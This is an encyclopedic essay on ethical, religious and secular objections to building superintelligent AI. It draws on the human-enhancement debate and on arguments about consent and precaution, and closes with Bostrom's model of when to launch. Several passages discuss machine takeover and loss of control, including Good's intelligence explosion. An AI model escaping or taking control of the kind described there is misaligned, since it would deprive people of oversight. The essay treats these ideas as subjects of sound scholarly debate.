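# Ethical and religious objections to building superintelligent AI and their effects on science and policy

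## What is being opposed, and what kinds of objection are there?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. A loose opposition of ethicists, religious bodies and AI scientists argues that nobody should build it, or at least not yet. Some of these people had earlier opposed plans to enhance the human body and brain beyond what health requires, and brought arguments from that dispute with them. The opponents agree on less than their joint letters suggest, because they object for different reasons and would be satisfied by different things.

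### Superintelligence and the AI of today

The definition above comes from Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Other definitions are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, uses "superintelligence" only for AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The difference between Hardin's "most" and the treaty's "all" would matter to anyone drafting a law. A system that outperformed every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but misjudged what a grieving client needed to hear could meet Hardin's definition without meeting the treaty's.

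Today's leading models are general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses that term for systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer, rather than just one. It calls their abilities "jagged" because, in evidence from before December 2025, the best systems answered graduate-level science questions as well as experts but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long task. Models have improved a good deal since, and any list of their failures goes out of date within months. Today's models differ from superintelligence in the breadth and degree of their abilities, so it is hard to say at what point one would become the other.

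Narrow AI does one kind of job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, gives self-driving cars as its example. Many opponents of superintelligence are keen on narrow AI. Hardin's release calls for controllable "tools" that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. "Tool" is a broader term than "narrow AI", since a general-purpose model can also be a tool when a person directs it.

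People can object to superintelligence without objecting to AI in general. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the demand as covering only actions that have a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The principle is clear but awkward to apply as a rule, because a company that improves a general model step by step may not know beforehand which step is forbidden.

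### Human enhancement

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) notes that ethicists mostly reserve the term for biomedical interventions such as cosmetic surgery, drugs that improve athletic performance or memory, and genetic changes meant to lengthen life. Eyeglasses and music lessons improve people too, but they play little part in the debate.

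Whether something is an enhancement depends on its use. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy cyclist who wants to win. Vaccines are harder to classify, because they can raise a healthy body's defences above the normal range, yet most people consider them ordinary medicine. According to the encyclopedia, the developers of even the most outlandish enhancement will almost always be able to point to some medical use for it. AI companies are in a similar position, since the general model that alarms their critics may also help to find new drugs.

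The labels "transhumanist" and "bioconservative" recur in this dispute. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human condition. Bioconservatives believe human nature sets moral limits on what biotechnology may change.

Superintelligence and human enhancement attract the same opponents partly because enhancement could itself produce a superintelligence. An entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that a superintelligence could be a machine or a biological being created by genetic engineering or otherwise modifying humans. Enthusiasts have also promoted the two together. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) recounts how the inventor Ray Kurzweil foresaw humans gaining near immortality by merging with robotic technology. The computer designer Danny Hillis was content with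 the prospect: "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it." Joy feared that something human would be lost through either robotics or genetic engineering. He doubted that the being in the silicon body would be Hillis, or human at all. He also worried that people might use genetic engineering to redesign themselves into several unequal species, destroying the idea of equality on which democracy rests.

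Human enhancement and superintelligent AI differ in a way that limits how far arguments about one apply to the other. Enhancement changes a particular person's body, and an adult can usually accept or decline it, though a future child cannot. A superintelligent machine could affect people who never had a chance to decline, without altering anyone's body.

### Three kinds of objection

An intrinsic objection is the claim that an act is wrong in itself, even if someone could do it safely. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected in roughly this way to psychotherapy by computer. His critic John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient must never be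 led to regard himself as a mere object. His objection was not purely intrinsic, because he also predicted that machine therapy would spread an image of humanity "prohibitively costly to human culture", which is a claim about consequences. But no clinical trial could have answered him, because his objection did not depend on whether the therapy worked.

A risk objection is the claim that an act is wrong because it may cause harm, so making the act safe would remove the objection. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited AI scientist, wants no one to advance to superintelligence until researchers have worked out how to design systems that cannot harm people. He grants that such systems could help solve major global problems.

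A consent objection is the claim that a few people have no right to impose a grave risk or change on everyone without their agreement. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made this objection in Hardin's release: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

If researchers proved that a superintelligence would injure no one, the risk objection would lapse. Aguirre's objection would stand until the public agreed, because a handful of companies would still be remaking everyone's world on their own authority. If the public instead voted to proceed despite the unresolved danger, that would settle the matter of consent but leave the risk unchanged. An intrinsic objection would survive both the proof and the vote, so it supports a permanent ban. That objection alone does not settle whether a state should enforce a moral conviction that many of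 its citizens do not share.

In practice the conditions are hard to pin down. Safety comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how much is enough. *An International Agreement* reports that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction, and asks what governments ought to do even if the figure is "only" that. Someone can therefore object on grounds of risk while expecting things to turn out well. If nobody ever demonstrates safety, the objection never lapses, and its holder ends up defending a permanent ban, just as someone who thinks building superintelligence is intrinsically wrong would. It is also unclear whose consent counts, since it is not obvious that a majority in one country can accept a danger on behalf of everyone else.

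Many people hold more than one of these views. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary", which combines a risk objection with what sounds like an intrinsic one. Such mixtures make alliances easy for now, because people with quite different reasons can sign the same letter while superintelligence is neither demonstrably safe nor popular. They would discover how much they disagree only if it were shown to be safe or gained public support.

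### Four kinds of demand

Objectors also differ over the remedy. A prohibition is a legal ban, which may be permanent or end when stated conditions are met. *An International Agreement* proposes a conditional ban, under which states would delay building superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards were in use.

A moratorium is a halt for a fixed time or until a review. For instance, an open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. A moratorium differs from a conditional prohibition in what happens if nobody acts. Work resumes when a six-month moratorium runs out, whereas a conditional prohibition stays in force until someone shows that its conditions have been met. Length does not reliably distinguish the two, because a moratorium can last longer than a prohibition.

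Public debate often blurs the two. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a "ban", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a "moratorium". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, accepted neither word and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the safety condition but omits the need for public support. By the definitions above, the letter asks for a conditional prohibition.

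People who ask for a slower pace want the work to continue, with more time between steps for testing, legislation and debate. Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, leaned toward this position when he warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters". Delay appeals to people who think safety research can catch up, but much less to those with an intrinsic objection, because it would only postpone what they consider wrong.

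Personal refusal to take part requires no law. Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to give up his work on software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous. He also repeated a call by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atomic bomb, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. A refusal takes effect immediately and commits only the person who makes it. Whether it slows the technology depends on how easily an employer can replace that person.

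### From Good to 2026

Today's objectors fear an idea that began as a hope. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the fear of a machine takeover back at least to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, gave the best-known account of how that might happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He opened it by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he expected the machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuits.

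The journalist and filmmaker James Barrat quotes most of Good's argument in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

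The explosion follows only if each gain in design skill is large enough to produce another, and if shortages of materials, energy or experimental results do not hold the process back, though Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow. His proviso about docility is even less reassuring, since it leaves people relying on the machine for the means of controlling it. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", and he thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

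Weizenbaum came to the subject through his own program, ELIZA, which imitated a non-directive psychotherapist, the kind who mostly hands the patient's remarks back as questions. Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapy because the patient supplied the knowledge of the world, so he didn't have to give the program any. Others hailed ELIZA as the start of cheap electronic therapy for the masses. Weizenbaum was astounded, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

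Weizenbaum wrote in the book that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He held that the limits on its use are a matter of "oughts", and that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" seems to leave open that a wise computer might someday qualify. The SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary from the Social Science Research Council, gives a sterner version, in which computers will always lack compassion and wisdom and should never make important decisions. Weizenbaum gave some grounds for that reading too, since he thought that a machine, having learned about the world without a human life, must always remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. Angus admired the book but complained that Weizenbaum attacks calculation at length and never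 works out what the judgement that should replace it consists of. Without such an account, it is hard to say which tasks computers should not be given.

In an April 2000 essay in the magazine *Wired*, Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, moved the argument from the uses of computers to research itself. He grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) together because their products might copy themselves, so that a single robot, unlike a bomb, could become many. He also argued that a small group could do great damage without rare materials or large plants, since knowledge alone might be enough. He judged defensive shields at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

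Joy cited the United States as a precedent because it had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons before the international convention of 1972. He acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Governments had developed those weapons for military use, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. One response, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), came out within weeks and dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Joy's case rests mainly on risk, although his remarks about humility and lost humanity would still apply if the technologies were proven safe.

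The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced a wide readership to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published an open letter acknowledging that AI might cause human extinction. The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it before the end of the year. The proposed international agreement came a month after the statement. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

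## What is the case against redesigning human beings?

The most developed versions of the intrinsic objection come from a dispute over biotechnology that began in 1997 with a cloned sheep. Over the next seven years, several writers tried to explain why designing people would be wrong even if the methods were safe. Their opponents suspected that much of the case rested on discomfort with anything new.

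### Repugnance as evidence

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, wrote a magazine essay against human cloning soon after scientists in Britain announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. In a longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) observes that almost everyone recoils from the idea of cloning a human being. He claims that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that no argument can fully capture. His best example is incest between father and daughter. People who cannot say exactly what is wrong with it when both consent do not conclude that it must be acceptable, and they would distrust anyone who explained the wrong only by the genetic risks of inbreeding. Kass puts cloning in the same class and concludes that widespread horror is prima facie evidence of a violation, and that anyone who wants to dismiss the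 horror as timidity or superstition bears the burden of argument.

Kass also tries to explain part of the horror. He argues that a clone would be the twin of its own parent, which confuses kinship. He also argues that choosing a child's genes in advance turns procreation into a kind of manufacture and gives the makers despotic power over the person they make. The last two objections apply to any designed child, cloned or not, so the essay became a starting point for the wider argument about enhancement.

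It is hard to tell whether revulsion reflects wisdom or prejudice. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriages between black and white people, and considered the feeling too deep to need a defence. Kass admits that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, "though, one must add, not always for the better". The psychologist Steven Pinker, in The New Republic's *The Stupidity of Dignity*, recalls that Kass himself came to prominence in the 1970s by condemning in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which most people now find unobjectionable. Others predicted at the time that children would suffer severe psychological damage on learning that they came from a test tube. Bostrom (2005) points out in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that this prediction proved entirely false.

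Kass could answer that later evidence may outweigh prima facie evidence. This is reasonable, since a reaction that nearly everyone shares may well respond to a harm that nobody has yet described. But it concedes a lot to his critics, because once the reaction has prompted people to look for the harm, their findings should settle the question. Kass also says that no argument can fully account for the horror of rape and murder, but the victim's suffering explains most of what is wrong with those acts.

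### Human nature and equal rights

In *Our Posthuman Future*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) built a case that depended on neither religion nor disgust. He based it on Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature has not made some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. In his view, equal rights rest on the observed fact that human beings are much alike beneath their differences of culture and appearance. Americans extended rights to women and black people as they came to see that both groups had the qualities that supposedly entitled white men of property to rule.

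Genetic enhancement could make that untrue. Rich parents would buy it first and build their social advantages into their children's genes, until humanity split into something like separate species. Inequality would grow, but Fukuyama considers it worse that the principle of equality would lose its foundation. He concludes that governments should regulate biotechnology to allow therapy and prevent redesign.

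People already differ a great deal, however. Fukuyama put the genetic share of IQ at 40 to 50 percent, and if inborn differences in ability were enough to destroy equal rights, they would have done so by now. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) answers that everyone has a human essence that "dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence". But that essence would presumably also survive a rise in intelligence. He needs to show that enhancement would alter the essence itself, and calling it "Factor X", as he does in his book, does little to show this. He also argues in the essay, more cautiously, that good traits depend on bad ones, so nobody can predict how removing one trait would affect the rest. Without jealousy, for example, he says people would never feel love. Better knowledge of genetics could in principle answer this objection, because it is about risk.

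Bostrom accuses Fukuyama of assuming that moral status is in fixed supply, so that granting it to new kinds of people must take it from some existing people. Western societies gave full status to women, non-white people and men without property without taking it from anyone else. The same laws already cover people of very unequal strength and intellect. The tallest 90 percent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10 percent, but they don't. Bostrom also doubts that enhanced and unenhanced people would form two separate camps, since differently enhanced people would form a continuum that overlapped with everyone else.

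Bostrom's logic is persuasive, but the political worry remains. In 1776 people justified excluding women and black Americans by claiming that they lacked intelligence. Reformers defeated that claim partly because it was false, and they would have had a harder time if it had been true.

### The quarrel over dignity

Kass and Fukuyama both say that enhancement threatens human dignity. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as a moral status, the inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a quality, a worthiness that some people have more of than others. He argues that a posthuman, a being with a far longer healthy life or far greater intellect than any present human, could have both. Kass's favourite warning is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose contented citizens lack dignity as a quality. Bostrom agrees about the citizens but points out that their rulers had deliberately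 stunted them, which is the opposite of enhancement. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that Bostrom takes the idea of dignity as a quality from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but ignores passages in which Kolnai warns against such a posthuman world.

Other critics would rather drop the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" in 2003. *Dignity as recognition respect* quotes her as saying that it "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". Pinker agreed when the President's Council published 555 pages on dignity in 2008. In The New Republic, he complained that the contributors held both that slavery takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can. He added that people readily trade dignity for other goods, as when they agree to a colonoscopy, and that despots have often imposed their own ideas of dignity on everyone else.

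Autonomy may not fully explain dignity, though. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* raises the case of voluntary slavery. If respect for persons meant only respect for their choices, someone who freely sold himself into slavery would suffer no affront to his dignity, and only some libertarians would accept that. The philosopher Suzy Killmister defines dignity more precisely, as the capacity to uphold one's own principles, but infants lack that capacity, so her definition is little use to someone who wants to protect a child from its designers.

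### The designed child

Autonomy gives little guidance about embryos either, because an embryo cannot consent to anything. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas addressed this problem in a book published in German in 2001 and in English in 2003. He starts from the idea that citizens of a democracy regard one another as free and equal, each the author of her own life, and argues that they can do so partly because nobody chose anyone else's genes. A parent who selects a child's traits makes an irreversible decision about another person. Habermas thinks upbringing is different, because an adolescent can criticise what her parents wanted for her and make something else of it, but she can't do this with her genome. The designed person is therefore related to her designer somewhat as a product is to its maker. Habermas concludes that enhancement would damage the equal standing that free people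 need. He would allow intervention against grave hereditary disease, where one can reasonably presume that the future person would agree.

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) also opposes enhancement, but he rejects a simpler version of this argument, in which design deprives the child of an open future. He points out that nobody chooses her own genes, and that a child without a designer gets hers by chance. Bostrom adds that good health, intelligence and self-control make more kinds of life possible than they rule out. He says that if playing Mozart to pregnant women were found to make their children more musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that a young violinist might later feel programmed by her parents.

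Critics also accuse Habermas of believing that genes fix a person's destiny. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that they misread his argument as one about empirical conditions and about means and ends. On a more charitable reading, a woman could have every opportunity and still reasonably object that someone else had designed her. It is harder to see why genes should be a special case, since parents also decide which language a child hears first and what she eats as a baby, and she can't revise those decisions later.

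### Giftedness and mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, asks what objection to enhancement remains when it is safe, fair and freely chosen. One of his cases is MicroSort, a technique for choosing a child's sex by sorting sperm before conception. He thinks something is wrong with it even though it destroys no embryos and would not lead to a surplus of boys, since the clinic offered it only to couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of.

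Sandel argues that people do not choose their talents or their children, and that it is good for them to see both as gifts. This teaches parents humility, spares people from bearing all the blame for the way they are, and gives the successful a reason to share with those who were less lucky. In his view, enhancement expresses and encourages a "drive to mastery" over what is given. As that drive grows stronger, humility and solidarity weaken, and people become responsible for more than they can bear. A coach who now blames a basketball player for being out of position may one day blame him for being too short. Sandel exempts medicine, because healing allows natural capacities to flourish. He also criticises ambitious parents who push their children through endless lessons and coaching, because he sees the same drive in them.

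Bostrom's reply to Kass, that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, also applies to Sandel. Sandel can refuse those gifts because he exempts medicine, but that exemption depends on a boundary between treatment and enhancement that is already blurred. He himself reports that American regulators approved growth hormone for healthy children who were expected to be very short. His prediction about solidarity also seems doubtful. A woman whose parents paid for her talent did no more to earn it than a woman who got hers by luck, so she would owe just as much to people without it. And if enhancement does show a bad attitude, that may justify criticising parents but not forbidding them to do it.

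### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether an objection to enhancement is really a preference for whatever already exists. Psychologists have found such preferences in many settings. In a survey of California electricity customers, 60.2% of those with reliable service wanted to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% wanted to keep their service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

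Suppose a safe, cheap treatment would raise everyone's intelligence by the equivalent of three IQ points. A critic expects the result to be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask the critic to consider a fall of three points instead. A critic who welcomed the fall would be consistent, but hardly anyone does. A critic who opposes both changes must believe that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Very few of the levels that human intelligence might have reached can be optimal, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were among them, and the critic has to explain why it is. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect that the critic favours the present level merely because it is the status quo.

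A defender of the status quo could give four answers. Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The difficulty of changing may outweigh the benefit, which is a fair reason for Americans to keep their old units of measurement. The possible losses may be much larger than the gains. Or there may be no duty to turn people into different people, even if those people would lead better lives. Bostrom and Ord think that all four answers fail for intelligence. Evolution shaped the brain for surviving on the savanna and having descendants, neither of which has much to do with living well in a world of paperwork and abstract reasoning. People would have to adjust only once, while the benefits would last. Greater intelligence might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics.

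Bostrom and Ord add a second version for anyone who still has doubts. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage, but doctors can offset the damage exactly with a permanent enhancement. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. It would be absurd to keep poisoning the water to prevent this. But letting the poison disappear produces the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned, so they conclude that enhancement would have been good in the first place.

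The test doesn't favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and alter their buildings, so leaving height alone is sensible. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord, its inventors, recognise, and that there is another way to meet its burden of proof. They concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

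The test also deals only with consequences, so it does not address Habermas's claim that designing a child wrongs her, or Kass's claim that cloning is a violation. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that Sandel may pass it, because he seems to want parents to control their children less than they do now. The President's Council, which worried about longer lives, did worse because it wrote that it would not want shorter ones either but did not explain why the present length should be about right.

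### Editing and selecting embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He was trying to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls were not ill, and doctors already had safer ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children, so the experiment was closer to enhancement than to cure. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

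American investors revived the idea in 2025. A start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to prevent hereditary disease, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A second company, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, together with an American scientific society and an industry group, called for a ten-year moratorium on editing that children would inherit. They objected mainly on safety grounds, so they did not need to take a side on the arguments about repugnance or giftedness.

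Clinics were already selling embryo selection, in which they test several embryos from the same couple and the parents choose which one to implant. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight both began offering predictions of intelligence, for about $6,000 to $50,000. Selection alters nobody's genes, so a moratorium on editing does not cover it, and a child cannot complain that someone changed hers. But Sandel's objection fits it very well, because parents who rank their embryos by predicted IQ are making the kind of choice he criticised in sperm banks that advertised their donors' colleges. Fukuyama's fear applies too, since the rich can most easily afford selection, although repeated selection within families would take far longer to divide the species than he imagined.

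### If the new being is a machine

Much of this case does not apply to building a machine, which can leave the human body unchanged. Kass was defending kinship, sex and procreation, and a machine need not disturb any of them. People may also feel repugnance at superintelligence, but they would need other reasons to explain it. Habermas's argument applies only if the machine is a person. In that case, its makers would have fixed its character more thoroughly than any parent could, and the machine would be the one with the grievance.

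Building superintelligent machines would leave humans as alike as they are now, so Fukuyama's basis for equal rights would still hold. But his question about what rights superior beings would claim over those they leave behind largely applies to machines too. He did not expect machines to be the main problem. The opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, reproduced by Macmillan, considers the self-replicating machines that Bill Joy feared and calls such threats "the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious". Fukuyama thought biotechnology more insidious because its benefits and harms are closely tied together. The same is true of general-purpose AI, which makes his confidence about machines hard to share.

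Of these arguments, Sandel's applies best to superintelligent AI, because it objects to an attitude rather than to changing anyone's body. A company that wants to build a mind able to solve every human problem shows the drive to mastery at least as clearly as a parent who chooses a child's height. But many opponents of superintelligence fear that people would lose control of it, which is hard to reconcile with seeing it as a pursuit of mastery. Sandel also based much of his case on what parents owe their children, and engineers have no such relationship to a machine.

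Bostrom defends human enhancement largely on the grounds that people should make their own decisions about their bodies and families, but even in 2005 he made an exception for a being powerful enough to take over the planet. He wrote that anyone who proposed to launch a supposedly friendly superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that doing so would be safer than the alternative.

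## What is the moral case against building superintelligence?

The arguments about designed children depended on contested ideas about human nature. Much of the secular case against superintelligence starts from the more ordinary idea that people shouldn't gamble with other people's lives without asking them.

### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. Altman's product might do much more good than saving five minutes, but nobody could reliably calculate the danger, and he had asked almost none of the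 eight billion people who would bear the risk. A safe landing would not excuse the driver, and the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5's release does not settle whether the gamble was fair.

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it would be hypocritical to condemn AI on principle for raising other people's risk of death, because many ordinary acts do the same. Nobody could drive, for example, if exposing a stranger to danger always required permission.

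Many philosophers still believe people have some right not to have such risks imposed on them, though they have trouble saying what it forbids. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that we can think about risk in terms of normalcy as well as probability. Normalcy is roughly a matter of how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. A fatal accident involving a careful driver needs a special explanation, such as a burst tyre. If engineers built a superintelligence without knowing how to control it and then lost control, that would hardly need explaining.

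Airline passengers choose to fly and know roughly how safe it is. People who live under the flight path did not choose the risk, but it is tiny and they can press their government to reduce it. A superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk they did not choose.

Vaccine mandates are a closer comparison, because they impose a risk on people who object. Smith and Silva (2022), in *Vaccine risk vs. vaccine mandates*, defend them even though the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. They argue that doing nothing also leaves people at risk, and that a government that refused to impose any risk could do virtually nothing. Both points apply to superintelligence. But manufacturers had tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before governments required them, and those governments mostly answered to voters. AI companies don't answer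 to voters, and nobody can measure the risk of human extinction in a trial on volunteers.

It is also hard to say what would count as agreement. In medicine each patient can refuse treatment, but Häggström points out that giving everyone on Earth that right would prohibit any project that affects many people. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks consent without an individual right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not specify how large a majority would meet its condition of public support.

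Paying for today's chatbot does not mean that a customer has accepted the dangers of a later system on behalf of her neighbours. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots, despite earlier talk of letting the public elect representatives to a governance board.

The consent argument rules out far too much if it gives each person a veto. It is much stronger as a demand that AI companies get democratic authority to build superintelligence, which none has obtained. That version of the argument supports holding a vote on superintelligence rather than banning it.

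### Precaution

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people must be careful on behalf of later generations, over whom they have power but whom they cannot consult. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that all previous ethics took the human condition as fixed. Modern technology can change that condition or end it, and people's power to act has outgrown their ability to foresee the results. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas concluded that people must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

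When the stakes are that high, Jonas would give the worse forecast more weight than the better one, an approach he called a "heuristics of fear". He thought people should imagine vividly what a technology might do to later generations, and let the prospect frighten them enough to act. He modelled this duty on a parent's care for a child, which the child does nothing to earn. He also thought it unjust to mock prophets of doom when their predictions fail, because they warn of disaster in order to prevent it. That is fair to some prophets, but when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the warning prevented it or was simply wrong.

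Nobody could obey Jonas's "never" literally. Häggström notes that crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. So there has to be a threshold for acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

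A more workable version of the rule shifts the burden of proof. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse to rely on the same evidence because so much more would be at stake. By the same reasoning, AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than critics having to prove them dangerous.

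The standard reply is that delay also leads to deaths, since about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Jonas could answer that these deaths, however terrible, do not threaten humanity's existence. The reply is stronger for other dangers to the whole species. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence might protect people from threats such as synthetic biology, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. Building and delaying would then both carry a terrible forecast, and Jonas's rule could not decide between them. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total danger if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined, and to increase it if not.

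### The case for building

Nick Bostrom has twice analysed the harm of delaying technology, with quite different results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. If people could one day settle the reachable part of the universe, each year of delay would prevent a vast number of happy lives. Yet he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its speed, because extinction would prevent all of those lives and delay only some.

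In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the effects on people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease soon will.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

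The second model allows people to wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which research reduces that risk. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if the result is negative. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these answers:

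| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months | 1.0% |

If safety research is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the model implies that people should launch after eight months, even with a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the model.

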